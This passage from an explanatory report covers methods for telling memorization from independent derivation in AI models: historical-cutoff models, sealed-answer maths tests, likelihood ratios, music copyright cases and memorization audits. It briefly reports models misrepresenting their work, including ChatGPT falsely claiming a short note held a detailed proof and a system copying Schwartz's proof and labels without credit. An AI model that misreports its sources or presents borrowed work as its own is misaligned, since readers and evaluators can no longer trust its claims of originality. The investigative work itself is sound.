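Telling a modern model to pretend it has an earlier cutoff is a poor substitute for using a model that has one. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that the instruction doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially if the knowledge is related to the question only through cause and effect. A model told the year is 2006 might never mention the 2008 financial crisis, yet still rate mortgage lending as much riskier than most people did at the time.

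Contamination remains a concern even with unsolved problems, though the lack of a known solution might seem to avoid the difficulty with dates. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* presents a benchmark of 68 problems, associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were still open in August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that even a carefully controlled test doesn't solve the problem of contamination. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes a range of cases. At one end, the model reproduces a solution already in the literature. Towards the other, it applies or combines known results in ways that can amount to real research. It can be hard to tell where on this range a solution falls.

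### Problems with sealed answers

An investigator can avoid relying on a cutoff by using problems whose answers have never been public. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, collects questions that its contributors met in their own work and have solved but not published. In February 2026 it released ten of these questions. It posted encrypted answers and made them readable about a week later, so that anyone could try the questions first.

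This takes a great deal of expert work. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year, and nobody can reuse a question once its answer is public.

Checking that the questions are suitable also makes it hard to keep the answers secret. The organizers tried about 20 candidate questions on commercial models beforehand. They turned off the setting that shares chats for training, but Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. For the second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) had contributors use only services that keep no data. They couldn't try the questions in advance on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the systems they later tested, because it wasn't available on those terms.

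Parts of two answers in the first batch turned out to be public already. Martin Hairer had posted a very short sketch of his proof on his homepage. ChatGPT cited the note and wrongly claimed that it contained a detailed proof. Tamara Kolda received a solution that was more efficient than her own and used an insight she had not had. She searched for a few keywords and found the main idea in an earlier paper. The organizers had used AI tests to screen out questions with earlier answers they didn't know about, but the tests had missed this paper. The idea was therefore available to the model, though the model may have found it independently.

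A sealed answer also doesn't rule out human help. OpenAI judged at least five of its ten attempts at the first batch of First Proof problems likely to be correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked promising, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. The First Proof organizers therefore ran the second batch themselves, with no human guidance during the test. The four systems they tested solved seven problems between them, counting solutions that needed only minor corrections.

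The second batch also showed that a model can rely heavily on published work even when the answer is secret. In 2025, Richard Schwartz published a proof that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, the loop made by giving the strip a half twist and joining its ends. For First Proof, he asked for a proof of the same bound when the triangles making up the strip can stretch and shrink, a case his theorem did not directly cover. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could adapt it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years.

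Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. One followed his paper line by line in places and even reused his labels, T, B, D and H, without citing him. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who submitted such a solution would have been accused of plagiarism. The fourth system tried to apply Schwartz's theorem unchanged and failed. The successful systems did more than retrieve a result, since they had to make the argument work for a different kind of map. But the central idea was Schwartz's, and crediting the systems with discovering it would be misleading. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes First Proof as a test on "genuinely novel mathematics", which is true of this problem's statement but much less true of its proof.

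Other solutions had little in common with the sealed answers. For a question about weighted coin tosses, the contributors' main idea was a connection to a well-known conjecture. One system missed this connection but proved some cases that appeared to be new. Another system solved a problem about random processes using a different approach from the contributors', and its solution impressed the referees. These differences are good evidence that the contributors' answers had not leaked to the systems. They are weaker evidence that the systems hadn't borrowed from other papers, because detecting that would have depended on the referees recognizing the source.

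The systems also improved quickly. In the third batch, which First Proof (2026) reported in October, ProofCouncil, a program that coordinates several models, solved nine of ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. The referees scored citations of earlier work separately and found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. Missing citations make it harder to find out what the model could have used. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) page includes the systems' logs and the referees' reports, so outsiders can look for uncredited sources.

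### Models trained on historical text

Even when an answer is sealed, the training data may contain a closely related proof, as Schwartz's problem shows. To exclude related work as well, a researcher can train a model only on text written before a discovery. If the dates are right, the model has no access to the discovery or to anything people later built on it.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights that they trained only on text from before 1931. *Time Machine Experiments* puts its training data at 260 billion tokens. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie can correctly name Franklin Roosevelt as the US president in 1936. Roosevelt took office in 1933, so some text from after the cutoff must have got into the training data.

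Old documents pick up new text when libraries add ownership stamps and catalogue entries, or when editors add notes. One model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". According to *Time Machine Experiments*, Talkie's developers avoided using modern AI tools to read scanned pages because those tools can insert present-day facts into historical text.

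Later training is another risk, since developers normally teach a model to answer questions using examples written by modern people or models. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913. Every answer in its examples uses only words from a source passage written before 1913, plus a short list of common words such as "the". But they used a current Claude model to write questions for the first 1,000 examples, which people then checked for knowledge from after 1913.

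To test the cutoffs, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and measured the probability each model assigned to their descriptions. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's probabilities changed little with the date of the event. This is good evidence that the cutoffs largely work, but it can't rule out a leak of the particular fact at issue in a dispute over one answer.

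These models are also much weaker than modern ones. On a set of easy school science questions, TypewriterLM got 43% right and Talkie 56%, while a modern model with only 4 billion weights got 77%. A historical model may therefore fail to rediscover a result simply because it isn't capable enough. A success would be more informative because it would show that a model can reach the result from earlier knowledge, but it wouldn't show that a different model, trained on the result itself, had reached it that way.

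One developer has tried something close to this with physics, training *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* to reason about experiments that pre-1900 physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect. Its published description says the base model was trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, but the description of a stricter version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, says the standard base model, apparently the same one, includes some later data. Hindsight also affected the choice of training problems, because the developer knew which observations would lead to new physics, whereas physicists in 1900 had to work out for themselves which puzzles were important.

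Recent cutoffs would be more useful for disputes about current research. *SciTBERT* (2026) is a family of models with a separate version for each year from 2013 to 2025. Its developers trained each version from scratch on scientific papers, patents and web text that existed by the end of that year. The models are small and trained to fill in missing words, so they can't write a proof. Training a state-of-the-art model for each year in the same way would cost far more.

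### Disclosure and proof of training data

Corpus searches and cutoffs depend on what developers disclose. Stanford CRFM assesses companies on a list of disclosures, the first 20 of which concern training data. In the assessment that covers o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI received credit for one of those 20, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. OpenAI did not disclose the size of the training data, its main sources or whether any outside party had access to it.

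Outsiders also have no easy way to check what a developer does disclose. Anyone who searches OLMo's published data has to trust that the Allen Institute published all of it. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to check such claims, called proof of training data. The developer records the order in which the model saw its data, fixes the random choices made in training and regularly saves copies of the weights. An inspector then repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training with the declared data and checks that each one leads from one saved copy to the next. The inspector can also test whether each saved copy is unusually good at predicting the text the developer says it had just been trained on, because models temporarily fit recent text better than older text.

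The inspector needs access to the data and the weights, which companies usually keep secret. Repeating parts of the training is expensive, and differences between computers can change the results slightly, so the inspector has to tolerate small mismatches. A single document is also easy to hide. If the developer secretly used a particular proof in just one stretch of the training and the inspector repeats 1% of it, the inspector has a 99% chance of missing that stretch. The method is much better at detecting a large undeclared dataset than at showing that a model never saw one particular paper. Even if the developer declares everything honestly, someone still has to search the data for the answer and paraphrases of it.

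## Work out how much similarity common building blocks explain

Even if a search finds a model's answer in the training data, the model may not have copied it, because some answers would match existing text anyway. Two students who add 36 and 59 correctly will both write 95. An investigator therefore has to compare how probable the match would be with copying and without it. Statisticians call the ratio of these probabilities the likelihood ratio:

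likelihood ratio = P(match given copying) / P(match given no copying)

The odds of copying, given the match, are the odds before considering it multiplied by this ratio. Suppose that evidence of access puts the odds at 1 to 1,000, and that a copyist would certainly produce the match. If half of all independent writers would produce it too, the ratio is 2 and the odds rise to 1 to 500. If one independent writer in a million would produce it, the ratio is a million and the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of copying. This is the logic behind the sliding scale in the Sheeran case, under which an accuser needs less evidence of access for an intricate work than for a simple one.

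### The four notes in "Shape of You"

The disputed phrase in "Shape of You" climbs the first four notes of the minor pentatonic scale, a five-note scale common in pop, rock, folk and blues. In A minor the notes are A, C, D and E, and Sheeran sings each one twice. Chokri's lawyers argued that nothing comparable had appeared in 250 years. Each side hired a musicologist, and both collected examples of the shared elements from other songs.

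Sheeran's expert, Anthony Ricigliano, found the same tune in Britney Spears's "(You Drive Me) Crazy". The guitar riff in Led Zeppelin's "Heartbreaker" and a vocal part in Tom Grennan's "Praying" have the same notes, but with the last one played only once. None of his examples had the exact pattern within a single bar, so how common the phrase looks depends on how much detail a match has to include. Zacaroli did not find the examples surprising. Melodies in this scale often move between A and E, and only two notes of the scale lie between them.

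Chokri's lawyers relied on the combination of features. Both hooks were vocal chants in short, even notes, with harmonies an octave apart and alternating vowel sounds. A combination like this can be very strong evidence when the features are unrelated. If four unrelated features each appeared in one song in ten, only one song in 10,000 would have all four. But features of a song are often related. Zacaroli pointed out that the whole melody of "Shape of You" moves mostly in short, even notes, so a chant without words would naturally do the same. Sheeran had also used octave harmonies elsewhere in the same demo. Multiplying the separate rates would therefore make the combination look much rarer than it was.

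The rest of the song also made the phrase more likely. The bass notes of the marimba part, transposed to A minor, were E, A, C and D. When looped, they contain the sequence A, C, D, E, and Ricigliano thought it natural that people improvising on top would arrive at the same pattern. Sheeran had used those four notes in order in at least five earlier songs, including "Don't" and "I See Fire". The relevant rate was therefore how often Sheeran would produce the phrase over this bass line, which is much higher than the rate for songs in general.

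An investigator should make the same adjustment for a model's answer. The answer should be compared with others written to the same question under the same instructions, because a prompt that asks for a proof by induction will produce many proofs with the same opening.

### Building blocks in American courts

American courts have used similar lists of earlier songs, mostly to decide what copyright protects. In Skidmore v Led Zeppelin (2020), the trustee for a late member of the band Spirit claimed that the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" copied the band's instrumental "Taurus". Both pieces have a descending chromatic line, which moves down by the smallest step on a piano. The jury found that Led Zeppelin's songwriters had access to "Taurus" but that the two works were not similar enough in the elements that copyright protects. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict and approved an instruction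 to jurors that copyright does not protect common elements such as descending chromatic scales, arpeggios and three-note sequences.

The court also abandoned its "inverse ratio rule", which had let accusers prove less similarity if they had strong evidence of access. It observed that access means less now that so many works are available online. Evidence of access still makes copying more probable, but it doesn't make a common phrase more distinctive.

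Gray v Hudson (2022) concerned a short repeating figure in Katy Perry's "Dark Horse" and an earlier figure in the Christian rap song "Joyful Noise". With the notes of the scale numbered from 1, both figures begin 3-3-3-3-2-2 in an even rhythm and then diverge. The plaintiffs' musicologist relied on a combination of such features and accepted that no single one was enough. A jury awarded $2.8 million, but the trial judge overturned the verdict. The appeals court agreed with her, holding that the shared part was a conventional arrangement of building blocks and that protecting it would come close to giving one songwriter a monopoly over two neighbouring notes of the scale.

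In Structured Asset Sales v Sheeran (2024), a company that owned part of the rights to Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On" sued over Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud". Both songs use a similar four-chord progression, with some chords arriving just ahead of the beat. Another federal appeals court held that even the chords and rhythm together were too common to protect.

These rulings don't establish that nobody copied. But the lists of earlier songs are also useful evidence about copying, because they show how often musicians use the same elements.

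### Calculating the chance of a match

Suppose that every phrase has four notes, each equally likely to be any of the five in a scale. There are then 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible phrases. Among 1,000 phrases written independently, the chance that at least one matches a particular phrase is:

1 − (624/625)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

So a search through 1,000 phrases has about an 80% chance of finding a match even if nobody copied anything. The chance is higher still if any matching pair counts. Among only 30 phrases, there is about an even chance that two are the same. This is a reason for caution when someone accuses a songwriter after noticing a resemblance, because a famous song gets compared with many others.

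The calculation depends on what counts as a separate choice. Sheeran's phrase has eight notes. Eight independent choices would allow 390,625 phrases, and the chance of a match among 1,000 phrases would be about 0.3%. But a songwriter who decides to sing every note twice has only four pitches left to choose, so the 0.3% figure would overstate the evidence against Sheeran.

Real melodies are also not spread evenly over the possibilities. Singers tend to move between neighbouring notes, and pop melodies consist largely of short fragments that occur in many other songs, especially if you ignore rhythm. If a phrase makes up 1% of all four-note phrases, instead of 1 in 625, a match among 1,000 is almost certain. If it is an awkward series of leaps that makes up only 1 in 100,000, the chance of a match is about 1%. The 80% figure is therefore too low for a simple rising scale and too high for an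 odd phrase.

The same method works for text, but the probabilities quickly become very small. A token's surprise, measured in bits, rises as its probability falls. A token with a probability of one half has 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of one quarter has 2 bits. A 50-token passage that averages 2 bits per token has 100 bits in total. The chance of writing exactly that passage is therefore 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, so even a trillion independent attempts would have almost no chance of producing it.

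Ordinary text, like melody, is more predictable in some places than in others. Once a writer has begun a standard copyright notice, the rest is easy to predict. If its tokens average 0.2 bits of surprise each, 50 of them contain 10 bits, and the chance of a match is about 1 in 1,000. So when two passages of the same length each match a source, one match can be much stronger evidence than the other.

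To estimate how likely a passage is to match by coincidence, an investigator needs a comparable model that did not train on the passage, given the same prompt. A model that has memorized the passage assigns it a high probability, which would make copying look like coincidence. The estimate applies only to exact wording. Two people are much more likely to have the same idea for a proof than to write it in the same 50 tokens, and nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a shared idea.

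### How much text matches without copying

Researchers who check models for copied text usually set a minimum length for a match rather than calculating how surprising it is. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, treated a test question as possibly contaminated if it shared a run of 13 words with the training data. Research on memorization often uses 50 tokens. Such thresholds are easy to apply to billions of documents, but 13 words of a legal formula count the same as 13 words of a poem. A low threshold flags stock phrases, while a high one misses short, very distinctive passages.

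A better check is to measure how much people's own writing matches the web. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They gave models ordinary tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, and measured how much of the output fell in runs of at least 50 characters that appear word for word online. Fifty characters is only about eight or nine English words, so some matches are inevitable. For some popular models, up to about 15% of the text matched, and a few of the answers across all models consisted entirely of text found online. People's writing for the same tasks matched far less.

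The human figure gives an idea of how much of the matching is due to common English phrases. The models' higher figure is good evidence that they reproduce more than people do, but it doesn't show which matches in a given answer came from memory. Models may also prefer conventional wording, which would raise the number of matches even when they hadn't memorized a particular document.

A long match can also occur when a search of the training data finds no copy. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Ken Liu, Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a model and identified passages that it could complete word for word. They then removed those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete many of them.

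Much of this has a simpler explanation than models arriving at long passages independently. The filter that removed the passages matched shared runs of words, and it left behind near-copies and shorter overlapping fragments. The researchers also showed that someone could deliberately build a training set from such fragments so that the model would complete a text the set did not contain. In other cases a model may only need to follow a pattern, as when it continues a list of consecutive numbers it has never seen.

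A model that completes a passage may therefore never have trained on a full copy of it. The probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ rules out chance, but it doesn't show whether the model got the text from the disputed document, a near-copy or a set of fragments.

### Shared mistakes and invented details

Correct answers to the same question match because the question has a correct answer. Suppose that two people each have a 90% chance of solving a problem. Working separately, they will both get it right 81% of the time, so their agreement is hardly evidence that one copied the other. Suppose also that their mistakes are spread evenly over 100 wrong answers. The chance that both make the same mistake is then:

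0.1 × 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.0001

That is 1 in 10,000. A shared wrong answer is therefore much stronger evidence of copying than a shared right one. Shared invented details are also stronger evidence, because nobody could discover them by studying the subject.

Feist v Rural Telephone, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1991, involved details of this kind. Rural, a telephone company, had put fictitious entries in its directory to detect copying, and four of them appeared in a directory published by Feist. Feist could not have found those entries through its own research. The court still ruled for Feist, because the names and numbers it had taken were facts that copyright did not protect. Developers and researchers can also plant test strings in training data to detect copying.

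Many children who add 36 and 59 forget to carry the 1 and write 85, so two children who both write 85 are less likely to have copied than two who share an unusual wrong answer, such as 73. Language models have common mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of benchmark results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models learn from much of the same text and may develop the same bad habits, so the rate at which people independently make the same mistake would be a badly misleading baseline for them.

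For a mathematical proof, the useful details are the ones that the mathematics doesn't require, such as an unnecessary lemma, an unusual order of cases, a misprint in a formula or a citation of a paper that doesn't exist. In the First Proof test, for example, a system reused Richard Schwartz's labels T, B, D and H. There are 358,800 ways to assign four different letters to four objects. Mathematicians don't choose letters at random, and T and B are natural abbreviations for "top" and "bottom", so the true chance of a match is higher than 1 in 358,800. The labels were still better evidence of borrowing than the correctness of the theorem, which any valid proof would share.

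### Coincidence in the Munich cases

A German court had to decide whether a language model could have produced song lyrics by chance. GEMA, which manages rights for composers and lyricists in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. It had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a named song's lyrics were, and received recognizable versions of them. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in the training data. It argued that the model stored only statistical patterns and that nearly all the outputs were hallucinations, meaning false or invented text, rather than word-for-word copies.

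On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court treated both the memorization of the lyrics in the model and their appearance in its answers as reproduction under copyright law. The court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, citing Cooper and Grimmelmann's essay, but it did not calculate a probability. A calculation was hardly necessary for a whole verse, but it would have been more useful for the songs "36 Grad" and "Männer", where OpenAI said the model had produced only fragments.

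A few wrong words don't make a long match much more likely to be a coincidence. Cooper and Grimmelmann reproduce a GPT-4 answer next to a *New York Times* article about taxi drivers. The model wrote "its yellow cabs" where the newspaper had "its signature yellow cabs", and left out some sentences, but several long paragraphs were otherwise almost identical.

OpenAI also tried to show that a user can make a model produce almost anything. It gave the model thirteen small puzzles, such as finding another word for "without breath" and working out 6 times 6, and told it to join the answers into a sentence. The model produced a mixture of lines from "36 Grad" and another of the disputed songs, "Atemlos durch die Nacht". The court replied that GEMA's short questions were nothing like these puzzles.

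The court was right to distinguish the two. The puzzles supplied nearly every word of the result, so the result was little evidence of what the model had stored. Cooper and Grimmelmann quote a joke by the economist Tyler Cowen that takes OpenAI's argument to its extreme. Someone who measures a toothpick precisely enough, and translates the measurements in the right way, can find a *New York Times* article in it. All the article's information then comes from the choice of measurement and translation. But a question that gives only a song's title contains very little information about its second verse, so the model must have got the verse from somewhere else.

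The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists OpenAI's appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The appeal was still open on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the music site laut.de. That day, Regional Court Munich I ruled largely for GEMA in a second case, against the music generator Suno, but that judgment was not yet final either.

Coincidence was a harder question in the Suno case because GEMA had put much more into its prompts. They included each song's original lyrics and title and a musical style, but no melody. Suno argued that the lyrics' syllable count and stresses largely determined the rhythm and the shape of the tune. GEMA replied that lyrics determine little more than which syllables a singer stresses. LG München I (2026) described the prompts as simple and open-ended, and said that the similarity between an output and the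 training data can be used to assess memorization.

GEMA had also chosen its evidence from many attempts. Its staff and lawyers entered 338 prompts for six songs, including 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 4 for "Mambo No. 5", and submitted the outputs that showed the resemblance most clearly. Suno's generator makes two recordings for each prompt, so GEMA had 352 recordings to choose from for "Atemlos" and 8 for "Mambo No. 5". If each recording had a 1% chance of closely resembling the song by accident, the chance of finding at least one match would be about 97% for "Atemlos" and 8% for "Mambo No. 5". If the chance for each recording were one in a million, even 352 recordings would give only about a 0.04% chance of a match.

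GEMA said that its other prompts had also produced infringing songs. If so, the selection matters much less, but the share of recordings that resembled the original would be better evidence than the best example. It would also help to know how often the same lyrics lead to the same tune when the composer has never heard the song. Frieler and Riedemann (2009), in *Is incidental re-creation likely to happen in pop music?*, designed a similar experiment in which people invented short, catchy melodies over the same common chord sequence. An investigator could test a music generator that had not trained on GEMA's songs by giving it all 338 prompts and counting the matches.

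## Test the model for recall: memorization audits

A memorization audit tests the model itself, so it can work even when nobody outside the company can search the training data. The investigator chooses inputs that a model should respond to differently if it has stored the content. Some audits need only a chat window, while others need the probabilities the model assigns to text, or the model's weights.

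### Extraction and partial prompts

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran an extraction test in *The Riddle Riddle*. They gave nine models the first 40% of the words of 30 riddles from the internet and asked the models to continue word for word. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared with the original, and counted 0.8 or more as near-verbatim. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles near-verbatim. All nine models completed a famous riddle whose answer is an echo, but there were others that none of them could complete.

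The length of the opening affects the result. In a pilot, the first 20% of a riddle was often too short to identify it, so the test could miss memorized text. After 60%, most of what remained was a stock question such as "How is that possible?" A model could guess that question without knowing the riddle, which would produce a false alarm.

Refusals and paraphrases also hide recall. GPT-5.4 refused to continue four of the riddles but continued them when the researchers asked again. Qwen3.5 closely paraphrased many riddles but reproduced only one near-verbatim, so counting only near-verbatim matches makes it look as if the model had memorized almost nothing.

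*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports a version of this test for multiple-choice questions. The experimenters hid one wrong option, told the model which option was right and asked it for the missing text. A wrong option is a good target because a model usually can't work out its wording from knowledge of the subject. On average, six models reproduced 14.2% of the hidden options exactly.

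The paper's headline figure is much higher, 72.5% of questions, because it also counts partial matches and a second task in which the model fills in a word missing from the question. A model can often guess such a word from the rest of the sentence, so 72.5% probably overstates how much the models had memorized. Running the same tests on questions written after the models' training cutoffs would show how much of that figure came from guessing.

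### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before a programmer fixed it, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. The original fixes are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

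OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each problem, GPT-5 had the original fix and the tests, and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of them. A judge model rated how much the answers revealed. In the cases that looked most serious, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself.

All three models reproduced original fixes or exact details of the descriptions for some problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the one-line fix and the line numbers where it belonged. This is hard to explain except as recall. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word.

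The GPT-5.2 example is weaker evidence of recall. The prompt included part of the description, which said that the program shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 named the right function and wrote the exact condition from the fix, which checks whether the username or the password is missing. OpenAI calls this the exact original fix, but the prompt contained half of the condition, and GPT-5.2 put the check a few lines too early, before the code that looks for the username in another place. The function's name is better evidence of recall than the condition.

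Faults in the benchmark provided another clue. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One set of tests can be passed only if the solution includes a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. Many correct solutions therefore fail, and a model that passes may well have seen the fix.

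GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem description didn't include. In its reasoning trace, GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", meaning versions of the web framework Django. The model had apparently learned about the parameter from release notes or similar material. It could have known about the parameter without memorizing the fix, and it still had to write the code.

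OpenAI published examples but not the share of problems that each model recalled, so the audit doesn't show how much higher the scores were because of recall. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases of recall. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

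### Planted strings

Someone who plans ahead can make recall much easier to measure by planting a random string in a document before publishing it. Suppose a mathematician adds a random six-digit number to a web page that contains a proof. Once a developer has trained a new model, an investigator measures the probability the model assigns to each of the million possible numbers in that position, and ranks them from most to least likely. The usual measure is called exposure:

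exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 19.9 bits. The exposure drops to about 10 bits if the number ranks 1,000th and to 1 bit if it ranks 500,000th.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is strong evidence. If the mathematician chose the number at random and the model never trained on it, the number is no more likely to rank first than any other. The chance that it ranks *k*th or better is at most *k* divided by the number of candidates, so the chance that it ranks first is one in a million. Each extra bit of exposure halves the chance of a false alarm.

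The mathematician has to choose the number at random. A model might rank 314159 first just because those are the first digits of pi. Low exposure is weak evidence that the model did not train on the page, since a model may train on a number once without memorizing it, or the developer may have removed the number. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, and it doesn't work for a document already published without a planted string.

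High exposure shows that the page, or a copy of it, was in the training data, but not that the model can recall the proof on that page, let alone that it used it in a particular answer.

### Membership inference

Most disputed texts contain no planted string. For these texts, an investigator can use membership inference, which means using a model's responses to a text to try to determine whether the model was trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studied the basic case, in which the investigator has one record and can query the model but not look inside it.

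The simplest method flags any text that the model predicts unusually well. This produces false alarms for text that is easy to predict, such as a standard copyright notice. Stronger methods train many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and calculate which group the audited model resembles more.

Researchers should report the share of training texts that a test detects when its false-positive rate is fixed at a low level, such as 1%. Suppose a test detects 5% of training texts at that rate, and an investigator applies it to 10,000 documents, 100 of which were in the training data. The test will correctly flag about 5 documents and wrongly flag about 99, so a flagged document probably wasn't in the training data. If half of the 10,000 documents had been in the training data, the test would correctly flag about 250 and wrongly flag about 50.

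Researchers disagree about how well these methods work on large models, a question addressed in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) tested one of the strongest methods on models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, training the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens. The method worked, but not very well.

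They measured the method's success by the chance that it would score a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing would achieve 0.5, and the method stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. This measure averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many texts the method detects at a low false-positive rate. Weaker methods that avoid training reference models can do little better than chance.

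Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference can't prove that a commercial model trained on a particular text, however good the method becomes. The accuser has to show that the test would rarely flag the text if the model had not trained on it. To measure this, someone would have to retrain the model without the text, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money.

Researchers have tried easier comparisons, but these have problems too. Texts written after the training cutoff can't be in the training data, but they also mention later dates and events, so a test may detect their age instead of whether the model trained on them. If researchers select comparison texts to remove such differences, the test detects little and applies to few cases. An author could compare a published article with unpublished drafts, but other people may quote or discuss the published version, so the model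 could predict it better than the drafts without having trained on the article itself.

Hayes and colleagues don't answer this objection, because they trained the models themselves and could measure the false alarms. Zhang and colleagues accept planted strings and the extraction of long passages as proof, since the chance of a false alarm in those cases is known or very small. Long passages still require some caution, because models have completed text that researchers had removed from the training data.

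Near-copies cause false alarms too. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flagged examples that were merely similar to training examples. They imagine an auditor accusing a company of using sensitive data, and the company discrediting the auditor in court by demonstrating these errors. Such errors are a serious problem for someone who has to prove that a developer used a particular document. They matter less for deciding whether a model derived an answer, because a model that learned a proof from a near-copy didn't derive it either.

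### Altered problems

An altered-problem test changes a familiar problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. For example, an investigator might change 36 + 59 to 36 + 57. The correct answer becomes 93, and a child who forgets to carry the 1 will write 83. A model that answers 95 may have recalled the answer to the original sum. The investigator should therefore record how many of the model's answers match the original problem, as well as how far accuracy falls.

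Fascendini and colleagues applied this idea to their 30 riddles in June 2026. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick. Each of the nine models answered every riddle ten times with extended reasoning turned off. They solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones, and 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles involved looking for a trick that wasn't there.

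The altered riddles weren't inherently harder. Among 100 adults, accuracy was 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so most participants had to work the answers out.

A model might also look for tricks in anything that sounds like a riddle, even if it doesn't remember that particular one. The researchers therefore compared each model's answers with how closely it had completed the riddle in the extraction test. An increase in recall of one standard deviation (a measure of how much scores typically vary) went with 43% higher odds of solving the original riddle and 24% lower odds of solving the altered one. This is much better evidence of recall than the drop in accuracy alone, because a general habit of looking for tricks wouldn't explain why models did worse on altered versions of the riddles they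 remembered best.

| Model | Near-verbatim completions | Originals solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 98% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 75% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73% | 50% |
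| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 74% | 51% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception. It could recite as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it solved most of the altered versions. Memorizing a riddle evidently doesn't prevent a model from detecting that the question has changed. The other models might also have done better with extended reasoning turned on.

### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

Researchers can use chess to compare familiar and unfamiliar problems without seeing a model's training data. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. Five hundred were common openings that each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another 500 came from playing ten random moves for each side and were not in the database. For the remaining 500,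 the researchers placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on the board at random.

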